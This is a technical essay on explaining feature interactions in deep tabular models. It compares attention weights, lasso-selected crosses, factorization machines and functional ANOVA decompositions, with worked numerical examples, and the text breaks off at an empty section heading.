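# Explaining Feature Interactions in Deep Tabular Models with Attention Weights and Sparse Pairwise Crosses

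## Sparse tables, feature crosses and the models that use them

Much of machine learning works on tables, where each row describes one case, such as an advertisement shown to a particular person, and each column records one property of the case. A model learns from past rows to predict an outcome, such as whether the person clicked. Neural networks trained on such tables often depend on combinations of columns. For example, a user's age may raise the predicted rating of an animated film and lower that of a war film, so neither age nor genre alone accounts for the prediction. Explaining feature interactions means identifying which of these combinations a trained model depends on, and how strongly.

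Some practitioners read the model's attention weights, the numbers by which certain networks multiply vectors before adding them. Others use the lasso, a statistical method that sets most coefficients to zero, to pick a short list from all possible feature pairs. Both results are easy to read but can be wrong about the model, partly because of the shape of the tables.

### Fields, one-hot encoding and embeddings

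A field is one column of the original table, such as city, device type or film. Most fields in click and recommendation data hold categories, and a model cannot multiply "Lyon" by a coefficient. One-hot encoding therefore gives each category its own binary column, and each of these columns is a separate feature. A field with 500 cities becomes 500 columns, and each row has a 1 in the column for its city and zeros in the rest.

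Encoding each category as its own column makes a table very wide. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Attentional Factorization Machines*, encoded 668,953 records from the MovieLens film site, each consisting of a user, a film and a tag that the user gave the film. The three fields became 90,445 features, so every row holds three ones and 90,442 zeros. Advertising tables can be much wider. The Criteo table, a standard test for predicting clicks, has 13 integer fields and 26 categorical ones, and Song, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *AutoInt*, put its encoded width at about 30 million dimensions, with over 99.99% of the entries zero. Collecting more rows does not make a table less sparse, because the new rows bring new users and items, each of which adds a column. The public datasets that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled for the ranking benchmark *UniRank* include one with 757 million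 rows and another with more than 42 million distinct items.

Neural models therefore replace each category with an embedding, a short vector of numbers adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. The embedding is $e_i = V_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the one-hot vector of field $i$ and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column per category, so the multiplication selects the column for the category present. Song and colleagues give each numerical field a single vector and multiply it by the field's value. *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar method to represent each row of Criteo as 1,026 numbers. Categories with similar effects on the outcome tend to end up with similar vectors, but no single coordinate has an assigned meaning.

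### What a cross adds

The simplest model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. Xiao and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an income example in which junior bankers earn less than junior engineers, but senior bankers earn more than senior engineers. The figures below, in thousands a year, are invented to fit that pattern. The last column gives the least-squares fit of a model that adds one occupation effect and one seniority effect, with the four groups equally large.

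| Group | Income | Best sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 50 | 42.5 |
| Junior banker | 40 | 47.5 |
| Senior engineer | 80 | 87.5 |
| Senior banker | 100 | 92.5 |

The sum puts junior bankers ahead of junior engineers, which is backwards. It has no choice: a single banker effect must be the same at both levels, while the data call for −10 among juniors and +20 among seniors. A cross repairs the fit. It is a new feature, the product of two others, and for binary features it equals 1 only when both equal 1. With it the model becomes

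$$\text{income} = 50 + 30\cdot\text{senior} - 10\cdot\text{banker} + 30\cdot(\text{senior}\times\text{banker}),$$

which reproduces all four incomes exactly. The last coefficient is the amount by which the effect of being a banker changes with seniority, and the formal definition of an interaction generalises this quantity.

Crosses can join more than two features. Song and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old boy and a video game, in which sex, age and product category together predict the click. Even pairs are numerous, because $n$ columns have $n(n-1)/2$ of them. A table with 1,000 binary columns has 499,500 pairwise crosses. MovieLens has 90,445 columns and about 4.1 billion pairwise crosses, although those that join two users or two films are always zero.

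There are far fewer pairs of fields than pairs of features. Criteo's 39 fields, for example, form only 741 pairs. But a field pair such as city and device type contains one cross for every combination of a city and a device type. An explanation that names a field pair is therefore much coarser than one that names a cross, and readers should know which kind they are reading.

### Pairs that never occur together

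The obvious model gives each cross its own weight $w_{ij}$, multiplied by $x_i x_j$. This fails on sparse data because many features never occur together. If features $i$ and $j$ never occur in the same training row, their product is zero in every row, so the training error does not depend on $w_{ij}$ and the usual penalty on large weights pushes it to zero. Almost all possible pairs are like this. A MovieLens record contains three pairs, so 668,953 records can contain at most about two million distinct pairs, fewer than one in two thousand of the possible crosses.

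Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, found a way round this. A factorization machine keeps the linear part and gives every feature an embedding $v_i$ of length $k$. The weight of a cross is then the inner product of two embeddings:

$$\hat y(x) = w_0 + \sum_{i} w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j, \qquad \langle v_i, v_j\rangle = \sum_{f=1}^{k} v_{i,f}\,v_{j,f}.$$

Rendle's example is a small set of film ratings. Alice has never rated Star Trek, so a separate weight for that pair would be zero. She gave Star Wars 1 out of 5. Bob gave Star Wars 4 and Star Trek 5, which moves the two films' embeddings closer together. The inner product of Alice's embedding with Star Trek's is therefore close to that of hers with Star Wars's, and the model predicts that she will dislike Star Trek. The model learns Alice's embedding from all her ratings and Star Trek's from all the ratings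 of that film, so it can estimate a weight for the pair even though no row contains both.

The saving in parameters is large. With the embedding length of 256 that Xiao and colleagues used, MovieLens needs about 23 million numbers in place of 4.1 billion. Nor does the model have to loop over pairs, because the double sum can be rewritten as

$$\frac12\sum_{f=1}^{k}\left[\Big(\sum_i v_{i,f}x_i\Big)^2-\sum_i v_{i,f}^2x_i^2\right],$$

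and its cost grows linearly with the number of non-zero features in the row. Rendle notes that a large enough $k$ can express any pattern of pair weights, but recommends a small one on sparse data, where the restriction helps the model to generalise.

The same sharing makes explanations harder to interpret, because a factorization machine can give a large weight to a pair that never occurred in the data. The weight accurately describes the model, which will use it if the pair appears later. But as evidence about Alice and Star Trek, it is an extrapolation from other pairs. Readers of a list of "the strongest interactions" can't tell which weights are extrapolated unless the list also includes how often each pair occurred.

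### Networks that cross and networks that mix

A factorization machine has one identifiable number for each pair of features. Deep networks can model combinations of any order but lack such a number. Google's Wide&Deep, a 2016 design for recommending apps, was a compromise that jointly trained a linear model on crosses and a deep network on embeddings. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), which still uses the design as a baseline, describes the linear part as handling memorization and the deep part as handling generalization. Engineers had to choose the crosses by hand or by search. Wang and colleagues left Wide&Deep out of their comparison on Criteo because they knew of no good method for choosing the crosses.

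Their Deep & Cross Network builds crosses automatically. It stacks all the embeddings of a row into one vector $x_0$ and passes it through layers of the form

$$x_{l+1} = x_0\,(x_l^{\top} w_l) + b_l + x_l.$$

In the first layer, entry $i$ of the result contains $x_i$ multiplied by a weighted sum of all the entries, so it includes the product of $x_i$ with every other entry. Each further layer raises the highest order of these products by one. In the best configuration on Criteo, six cross layers needed only about 12,000 parameters, compared with about 2.1 million in the hidden layers of the deep network that ran beside them.

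Such a model is not easy to interpret, even though its crosses are explicit. The entries of $x_0$ are mostly coordinates of embeddings, so a typical cross multiplies, say, the third coordinate of a city's embedding by the fifth coordinate of a device's, and its coefficient combines weights from several layers. Song and colleagues write that finding out which combinations are useful in such a network "is not trivial".

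Interactions are even harder to identify in an ordinary deep network. Each unit in its first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the embedding coordinates and applies a nonlinear function, typically ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. For two binary inputs, ReLU$(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only when both are 1, so it is exactly a cross, while ReLU$(x_1 + x_2)$ is just the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and contains no interaction. The two units have the same weights and differ only in the constant. A real network has thousands of these units, and later layers add or cancel their outputs and apply the nonlinear function again. No parameter belongs to a particular pair, which is why Xiao and colleagues say that the contribution of each interaction in these models is unknown.

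### Prediction on tables in late 2026

Tabular models today fall into three families. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the combined errors of the trees before it. Networks trained per table, including the designs above, learn their weights from the table at hand. Tabular foundation models are already trained, usually on synthetic tables, and take the labelled rows of a new table as part of their input. They then predict the missing labels without updating their parameters (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026, *TabOmics*).

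Foundation models now lead on ordinary tables of moderate size. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), the technical report released with the model in September, the family's best model ranked first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark. It beat RealMLP, the strongest competitor that isn't a foundation model, on 96% of the data splits. By November, an Amazon model led among single models on TabArena, according to *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026).

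Foundation models' lead shrinks or disappears on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that trees and networks trained separately on each table did better on large tables and on grouped ones, where the test rows come from, say, a hospital absent from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed that gap, but Prior Labs still found tuned and ensembled conventional networks ahead on grouped, temporal and large datasets, though its model matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. In biomedicine, *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) likewise found foundation models strongest as a family, with trees and tuned networks often preferable when training resources or prediction time are limited.

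Most click tables are too large for TabPFN-3.5, which supports training sets of up to a million rows and 6,000 features. Criteo, for example, has about 41 million rows. Companies that rank advertisements and videos still train their own networks. Current research in that area favours architectures that process a user's past behaviour and the other fields together, and Li and colleagues class the successor to the Deep & Cross Network as a conventional baseline. Work on crossing networks continues, though, and *ML-DCN* (2026) describes one for advertisements at Pinterest.

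Tabular foundation models average several passes over a table, and López-García and colleagues point out that on very wide tables, each pass of TabPFN-3.5 covers only a subset of the columns. A pass cannot capture an interaction between two columns unless it includes both, however strong the interaction is in the data.

### Attention and the lasso

Attention is a way of adding up vectors with weights that depend on the input. The model computes a score $s_j$ for each vector $u_j$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

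$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j u_j.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vectors belong to pairs of features in an attentional factorization machine and to fields in AutoInt. In both models, a vector's weight can fall because another vector's score rose, even if its own score stayed the same. The contribution to the output also depends on the vector itself, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

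The lasso is a regression with a charge on the size of the coefficients. Given an outcome $y$ and candidate features $z_1,\dots,z_p$, which may include crosses, it looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y_n-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j z_{nj}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|.$$

An L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so the coefficient of a feature that improves the fit too little stays at exactly zero. With a single standardised feature whose average product with the centred outcome is $c$, the fitted coefficient is zero when $|c|\le\lambda$, and otherwise it is $c$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$. A penalty on squares, which is more common in neural networks, shrinks coefficients but seldom makes any of them exactly zero. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features in the model, so the number of "selected interactions"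 a paper reports depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Either method will nearly always return an explanation that makes sense to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible from faithful explanations of language models, and the distinction applies equally to tabular models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. If an explanation of a film recommender names age and genre as the strongest pair, most readers will find it plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model depends almost entirely on the cross of user and film, and hardly on age.

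An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes settings, such as when a judge consults a prediction of reoffending.

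Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. Tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgements of an explanation's quality. They should not rely on the correct answers either, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. In the income table, for example, a faithful explanation of the purely additive model must report no interaction between occupation and seniority, even though the two do interact in the world. They also do not accept without testing that a design is "inherently interpretable", and they give attention as an example of a mechanism that had this reputation until researchers tested it. The lasso needs similar caution when it is used to explain a neural network. Its coefficients show how the lasso makes its own predictions, and the two models must be compared before those coefficients can tell us anything about the network.

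Such tests are always indirect. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies with different assumptions, and that the results vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail somewhere, and call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. A list of twenty crosses might describe a recommender well for frequent users and badly for those with three ratings each, and a useful report would score the two groups separately.

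## Deciding what counts as an interaction before measuring it

Two analysts can explain the same network correctly and still publish different lists of its strongest interactions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces most conflicts of this kind to differences in how methods handle interactions and correlated features. Analysts also choose an output scale, a coding for the features and a set of rows, often by accepting a software package's defaults. Nobody can test whether a list is faithful until these choices are explicit, because they determine what the list should be faithful to.

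### Non-additivity and the mixed difference

*Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (Lim and Hastie, 2013) gives the usual definition of an interaction. A function $f(x,y)$ contains an interaction when it cannot be written as $g(x)+h(y)$ for any functions $g$ and $h$. An interaction need not be a product, since $\sin(x+y)$ contains one just as $xy$ does.

Checking for one takes four predictions. Pick two values $a$ and $a'$ of the first feature and two values $b$ and $b'$ of the second, and compute the mixed difference:

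$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(a,b') - f(a',b) + f(a',b').$$

This is the effect of changing $a'$ to $a$ when the second feature is $b$, minus the effect of the same change when it is $b'$. If $f = g + h$, every term cancels and $\Delta = 0$. Conversely, if $\Delta$ is zero for every $a$ and $b$ with $a'$ and $b'$ held fixed, then $f(a,b) = f(a,b') + [f(a',b) - f(a',b')]$, which is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. For the incomes of bankers and engineers in the previous section, the mixed difference is $100 - 80 - 40 + 50 = 30$, which equals the coefficient on the cross.

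Whether two features interact depends on which values they can take. ReLU$(x_1+x_2)$ is additive when each input is 0 or 1, but has a mixed difference of $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$ when each input is 1 or −1. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this function as an example of an interaction.

For smooth functions of continuous features, interactions can also be defined with derivatives. According to *SAILS* (2026), two features interact exactly when the expected square of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j \partial x_l$ is above zero. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so this derivative is zero almost everywhere, even where features interact. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, therefore exclude such networks from the derivative definition. Sparse tables need a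 definition based on differences because one-hot columns have no values between 0 and 1.

When a model has more than two features, the mixed difference of one pair can depend on the values of all the others. If the output contains $\beta_{12}x_1x_2 + \beta_{123}x_1x_2x_3$ and the features are binary, the mixed difference of the first two is $\beta_{12}$ when $x_3 = 0$ and $\beta_{12}+\beta_{123}$ when $x_3 = 1$. Averaging over every setting of the other features takes exponentially many predictions. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu use only two settings, the other features' values in the row they are explaining and their values in a neutral baseline, and average the two squared mixed differences.

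When a categorical field such as city is one-hot encoded, a mixed difference between the Lyon and Paris columns requires an impossible row, because no row can contain both cities. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, warn that one-hot encoding leads analysts to study "fictitious interactions" of this sort. Changing whole fields avoids this, for example by comparing Lyon with Paris and phone with desktop. A field with 500 cities and one with three devices have $499 \times 2 = 998$ independent mixed differences, and the pair of fields is additive only if all of them are zero.

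### The output scale

A click model usually computes a score, the log-odds of a click, and converts it to a probability. An analyst can explain either, and whether two features interact can depend on which one the analyst chooses. Suppose a model predicts a click probability of 0.10 when two binary features are both absent, 0.20 when either is present alone, and 0.40 when both are present.

| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference |
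|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Log of probability | −2.30 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.17 |

Each feature doubles the probability whether or not the other is present, so the features don't interact on the log scale. In percentage points, each feature's effect is twice as large when the other is present.

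Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The mixed difference in risk is +2.99 percentage points, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. But asbestos multiplied the risk of non-smokers by 6.1 and that of smokers by only 4.7, so the interaction is negative on the log scale. If two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is, by itself, relatively uninteresting.

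Reversals, such as the one between bankers and engineers, are an exception. A transformation that preserves the order of incomes keeps bankers below engineers among juniors and above them among seniors, so it cannot make the effect of occupation the same at both levels.

The scale problem particularly affects click models because the logistic function is curved. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, show that the interaction in probability can be non-zero even when the coefficient on the cross is exactly zero, and that its sign can differ between rows. For example, in a model where two features each add 1 to the log-odds and there is no cross, the mixed difference in probability is +0.078 for a row that starts at 4.7% and −0.078 for a row that starts at 73%.

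Log-odds are the better choice for studying how a network computes its score, because the network adds its terms on that scale. Probabilities matter more when someone has to act on the result. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The chance of a cure rises by a larger ratio in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second.

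### Main effects hidden in a product

A cross looks like an interaction and nothing else, but much of it may be main effect, the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. For two independent binary features that each equal 1 half the time,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

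The two middle terms each involve a single feature. Each of the three varying terms has a variance of 1/16, so main effects account for two thirds of the variance of this "pure" product.

The interaction's share of the variance depends on how common the features are. If they equal 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the share is $(1-p)(1-q)/(1-pq)$. This is 98% for two features each present in 1% of rows, and about 5% for two each present in 90%. Crosses of rare one-hot columns are therefore nearly all interaction, whereas a cross of two common flags, such as "logged in" and "on a phone", is nearly all main effect.

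The same freedom makes the coefficients of an additive model with crosses hard to interpret. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that shifting the features by constants before multiplying them moves weight between the main effects and the cross without changing any prediction. For example, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has two main effects and a cross, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which has only a cross and a constant. The mixed difference is 1 for both forms because it depends only on predictions.

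### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA is a rule for making the split unique. It writes the output as

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

and requires each component to average zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed. An interaction then contains nothing that a main effect could have expressed. For independent features, the components are simple averages: $f_0$ is the mean output, $f_i(x_i)$ is the mean output given $x_i$ minus $f_0$, and $f_{ij}$ is the mean given both features minus $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$.

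For the four incomes with groups of equal size, $f_0$ is 67.5, seniority contributes ±22.5, occupation ±2.5 and the interaction ±7.5. Bankers earn 5 more than engineers on average. In the model with a cross, the banker coefficient was −10 because it applies only to juniors. Both numbers are correct, but calling either one "the effect of being a banker" will mislead some readers.

The split also depends on the assumed distribution of the features. If 90% of the people in each occupation were junior, the average effect of being a banker would be $0.9\times(-10) + 0.1\times 20 = -7$. With as many bankers as engineers, the variance of the interaction component would fall from about 56 to about 20, even though the four incomes and their mixed difference of 30 would stay the same.

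Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition for tree models with a procedure they call purification, which stores each pairwise effect as a table. It subtracts each row's weighted mean from that row and adds it to the corresponding main effect, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until all the means are zero, and finally moves the means of the main effects into the constant. These steps leave the model's predictions unchanged. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this oddity. The weights can matter as much as the procedure, since the purified effects sometimes changed dramatically when the team replaced the observed distribution with a uniform one.

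Purification can also change how we interpret benchmark results. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined simulated genetic data from an earlier test of random forests, which included datasets labeled "interaction only" and "synergistic". After purification, these two datasets had equally strong interactions, but the synergistic one had main effects three times as large. A method that did better on the synergistic data might have benefited from its larger main effects.

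### Correlated features

When features are correlated, "the mean output given $x_i$" can mean several things. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of filling in the remaining features. The baseline version sets them to fixed reference values. The marginal version draws them from the data regardless of $x_i$, which can create combinations that never occur. The conditional version draws them from rows that share the value of $x_i$.

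The conditional version can give a nonzero interaction for a model that has none. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Because of this correlation, the mean output is $1.9x_1$ given $x_1$ and $1.9x_2$ given $x_2$. These main effects sum to $1.9(x_1+x_2)$, so the interaction term must be $-0.9(x_1+x_2)$ to recover $f$. The baseline and marginal versions give an interaction of zero.

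Another extension to correlated features requires only that each component be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. This condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, also leaves $x_1 + x_2$ without an interaction. But Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that this is the only orthogonality that remains when features are dependent. The main effects can still be correlated with each other, so the variances of the components need not add up to the variance of the output, and "20% of the variance comes from interactions" no longer has its usual meaning.

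*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki et al., 2026) describes marginal explanations as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". In its survival models, a feature the model ignores gets a marginal effect of zero, but it can get a nonzero conditional effect if it is correlated with a feature the model uses. The conditional version is therefore the wrong default for identifying which feature combinations a trained network depends on.

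### Features that always coincide

If two binary features are equal in every row, the columns $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are identical. The models $3x_1$, $3x_2$ and $3x_1x_2$ therefore make the same predictions on all the data, and adding more rows of the same kind does not help distinguish them. Ferrere and colleagues use this case in their paper on categorical inputs to show that attributing the signal to one feature or the other is arbitrary.

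The same problem can arise in sparse tables even when two values do not coincide exactly. If a user always appears with the same tablet, the cross of user and tablet equals the user's column in every row, even if many other people use that tablet. No analysis of those rows can determine whether the user likes a film specifically on that tablet or on any device. Ferrere and colleagues resolve such ties by convention, admitting main effects before pairs. Under this rule, main effects alone almost perfectly reproduced a classifier's output on 8,124 mushrooms described by 22 fields, but they explained only 0.3% of the variance in a network's output on poker hands.

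A trained network, unlike the data, produces an output for the missing combinations. For a row with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the model $3x_1$ returns 3 and the model $3x_1x_2$ returns 0, so the mixed difference can distinguish the two functions. But these outputs are extrapolations, like a factorization machine's weight for a pair that never occurred.

### Four quantities with one name

Work on tabular models uses "interaction" to mean non-additivity of the output, the coefficient on a pairwise cross, dependence between two features in the data, or a large attention weight. The mixed difference measures the first, and the other three can be large even when the mixed difference is zero.

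A coefficient on a cross equals the mixed difference only if the analyst can switch both features on and off separately, uses the scale on which the model adds its terms, and finds no other term that contains both features. One-hot fields fail the condition about switching. In a factorization machine, which gives each pair of features the inner product of their embeddings as a weight, changing Paris to Lyon and desktop to phone gives

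$$\Delta = \langle v_{\text{Lyon}} - v_{\text{Paris}},\; v_{\text{phone}} - v_{\text{desktop}}\rangle.$$

If Lyon and Paris have the same embedding, both cities can have a weight of 6 with phone and still show no interaction with device. Specialists often misinterpret coefficients too. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none of the articles interpreted the coefficient correctly.

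Dependence between features is a property of the input data. If young users watch more horror films, age and genre are dependent, even when a model only adds an age effect and a genre effect. Two independent coin flips, however, interact completely if the output is 1 only when they differ. Some studies that recover a graph of related features use "interaction" to mean dependence. Measures based on variance can mix dependence with non-additivity. Fumagalli and colleagues, for example, found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude in a model of Californian house prices, which they interpreted as redundancy.

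Attention weights are always positive, so every candidate pair receives some weight, even pairs that don't affect the output. The closest direct comparison concerns single features. Ferrere and colleagues explained a transformer trained on poker hands, whose category depends almost entirely on the ranks of the cards. Their decomposition gave ranks roughly ten times the importance of suits. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, spread importance far more evenly, greatly overestimating the suits.

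### Which rows, and a claim about what

An interaction can be large in every row but not appear in a summary of the dataset. Herbinger and colleagues give the example $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of $X_1$ is $3x_1$ in half the rows and $-3x_1$ in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They divide the data into regions, here by the value of $X_2$, within which different explanation methods agree. Signed mixed differences can cancel too, so a summary should average their absolute values or squares. Even then, a cross that changes the log-odds by 2 in one row out of 10,000 adds only 0.0002 to the mean absolute value, though it may decide the prediction for the people affected.

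Claims about a model also differ from claims about the world. A recommender may contain a strong interaction between age and genre because the site mostly showed animated films to families. The interaction exists in the model, and perhaps in the logged clicks, but it does not establish that an older user would click on a war film if shown one. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* makes the same distinction in epidemiology, between statistical interaction, which depends on the model, and biological interaction, in which causes act together. It warns against inferring biological interaction from statistical interaction. A causal claim needs either an experiment that assigns all four combinations at random or a defensible adjustment for confounding.

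### A specification to fill in first

Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that practitioners settle four questions: whether to explain one prediction or the whole model; whether to report single features, groups or interactions; how much the feature distribution should influence the explanation; and how much higher-order interactions should influence it. Sparse tables also require decisions about scale, coding and pairs that the data cannot separate. The example entries below are for a click model.

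| Decision | Options | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability, log-odds, other score | Log-odds of a click |
| Meaning of "interaction" | Non-additivity, coefficient, dependence, attention weight | Non-additivity, by mixed difference |
| Unit | Pair of fields, or named values | City and device: Lyon against Paris, phone against desktop |
| Other features | Baseline, the row's own values, marginal or conditional average | The row's own values, so three-way effects count |
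| Main effects | Not reported, or split off by functional ANOVA with stated weights | Not reported |
| Rows | One row, or a named summary over many | Mean absolute value over 10,000 test rows |
| Inseparable or rare pairs | Exclude, flag, or assign by a stated rule | Flag pairs with fewer than 50 joint rows |
| Claim | This model, the data, or causes | This trained model only |

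## Reading attention over feature pairs and between fields

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain because the model already computes them for every row. Their meaning depends on where the attention sits in the network. An attentional factorization machine multiplies each weight by a vector for a pair of features, whereas AutoInt multiplies each weight by a vector for a single field, so two fields in AutoInt can have a large weight between them without interacting.

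### Attention over explicit pairs

A factorization machine weights a cross by the inner product of two embeddings, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. Xiao and colleagues' attentional version postpones the addition. For the embeddings (2, −1) and (3, 4), it keeps the vector of products (6, −4), written $v_i \odot v_j$, while a factorization machine keeps only their sum, 2. Each pair of non-zero features in a row yields one such vector.

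A small network scores each vector, and a softmax over all the pairs in the row turns the scores into weights:

$$a'_{ij} = h^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W (v_i\odot v_j)\,x_i x_j + b\big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a'_{ij})}{\sum_{(k,l)} \exp(a'_{kl})}.$$

The parameters $W$, $b$ and $h$ are the same for every pair. The model then adds up the weighted vectors and converts the total to a number with one more learned vector, $p$:

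$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + p^{\top} \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,(v_i \odot v_j)\,x_i x_j .$$

Xiao and colleagues use a network to compute each $a_{ij}$ from the embeddings, so that pairs that never occur in training still get a weight. If each $a_{ij}$ were a separate parameter, the training data could not determine it for those pairs, which is also why separate cross weights fail on sparse tables.

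They tested the model on two tables, Frappe and MovieLens. Frappe contains 96,203 records of people using phone apps, each with a user, an app and eight context fields such as weather and city, which together make 5,382 binary features. MovieLens contains users, films and tags. They gave each real record the target 1 and added two random negative records with the target −1. The model's root mean square error on Frappe was 0.310, compared with 0.339 for a standard factorization machine and 0.325 for Wide&Deep. On MovieLens, its error was 0.433, compared with 0.474 for the factorization machine and 0.451 for Wide&Deep. The attention network added fewer than 100,000 parameters.

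Later comparisons were less favourable. Song and colleagues tested standard and attentional factorization machines on four datasets. The standard version weights all feature pairs equally, while the attentional version learns the weights. They measured how often each model scored a random positive case above a random negative one. The attentional version did better on the advertising datasets Criteo and Avazu, but worse on KDD12 (0.766 against 0.776) and slightly worse on MovieLens-1M.

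### Attention times score

The last step of the model is linear, so the prediction splits exactly into one term per pair. Call $s_{ij} = p^{\top}(v_i \odot v_j)\,x_i x_j$ the interaction score. The pair then adds $a_{ij}s_{ij}$ to the prediction. Here is an invented row with three pairs:

| Pair | Attention | Interaction score | Contribution | Total without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −1.25 |
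| B | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.63 |

The contributions add up to −0.47. Pair A receives the most attention but contributes the least. Pair B receives half as much attention, but its contribution is twenty times as large in magnitude. The attention weights also don't show that B lowers the prediction, because softmax weights are always positive.

The last column shows how the total would change if the row lacked a pair and the softmax shared that pair's weight among the others. Without A, the weights of B and C would rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the total would fall by 0.78, more than the 0.66 change from dropping B. Pair A adds almost nothing itself, but its presence lowers the weights of the other two. Attention times score therefore measures what a pair "contributes" to the total, but showing that the pair "matters" requires an experiment that changes the input.

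Xiao and colleagues published the attention weight and interaction score of each feature pair for three MovieLens test records. They first trained the model with equal weights, then froze the embeddings and trained only the attention network, which improved performance by about 3%. Freezing the embeddings also kept the interaction scores the same. In the first record, the weights and scores were 0.34 and −1.81 for user and film, 0.27 and −2.65 for user and tag, and 0.38 and 4.55 for film and tag. The user–film pair had more attention than the user–tag pair, but its contribution (weight times score) was smaller in magnitude, at −0.62 against −0.72.

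The model predicted 0.03 for this record with equal weights and 0.39 with learned weights. The correct answer was 1. Xiao and colleagues point to the greater weight on film and tag, but nearly half of the rise came from the lower weight on user and tag, a pair that had been pulling the prediction down. Across the three records, the learned weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.42, while the sizes of the scores ranged from 1.00 to 4.68. The pairs differed mostly in their scores, which a display of attention leaves out.

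Even the product of a pair's attention weight and its score is not a mixed difference, for the same reason that a factorization machine's pair weight is not. The softmax also makes each pair's weight depend on the other pairs. In a MovieLens record, changing the film changes the weight on the user–tag pair, so the model contains three-way interactions although its formula has only pairwise terms.

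### Attention by order in InterHAt

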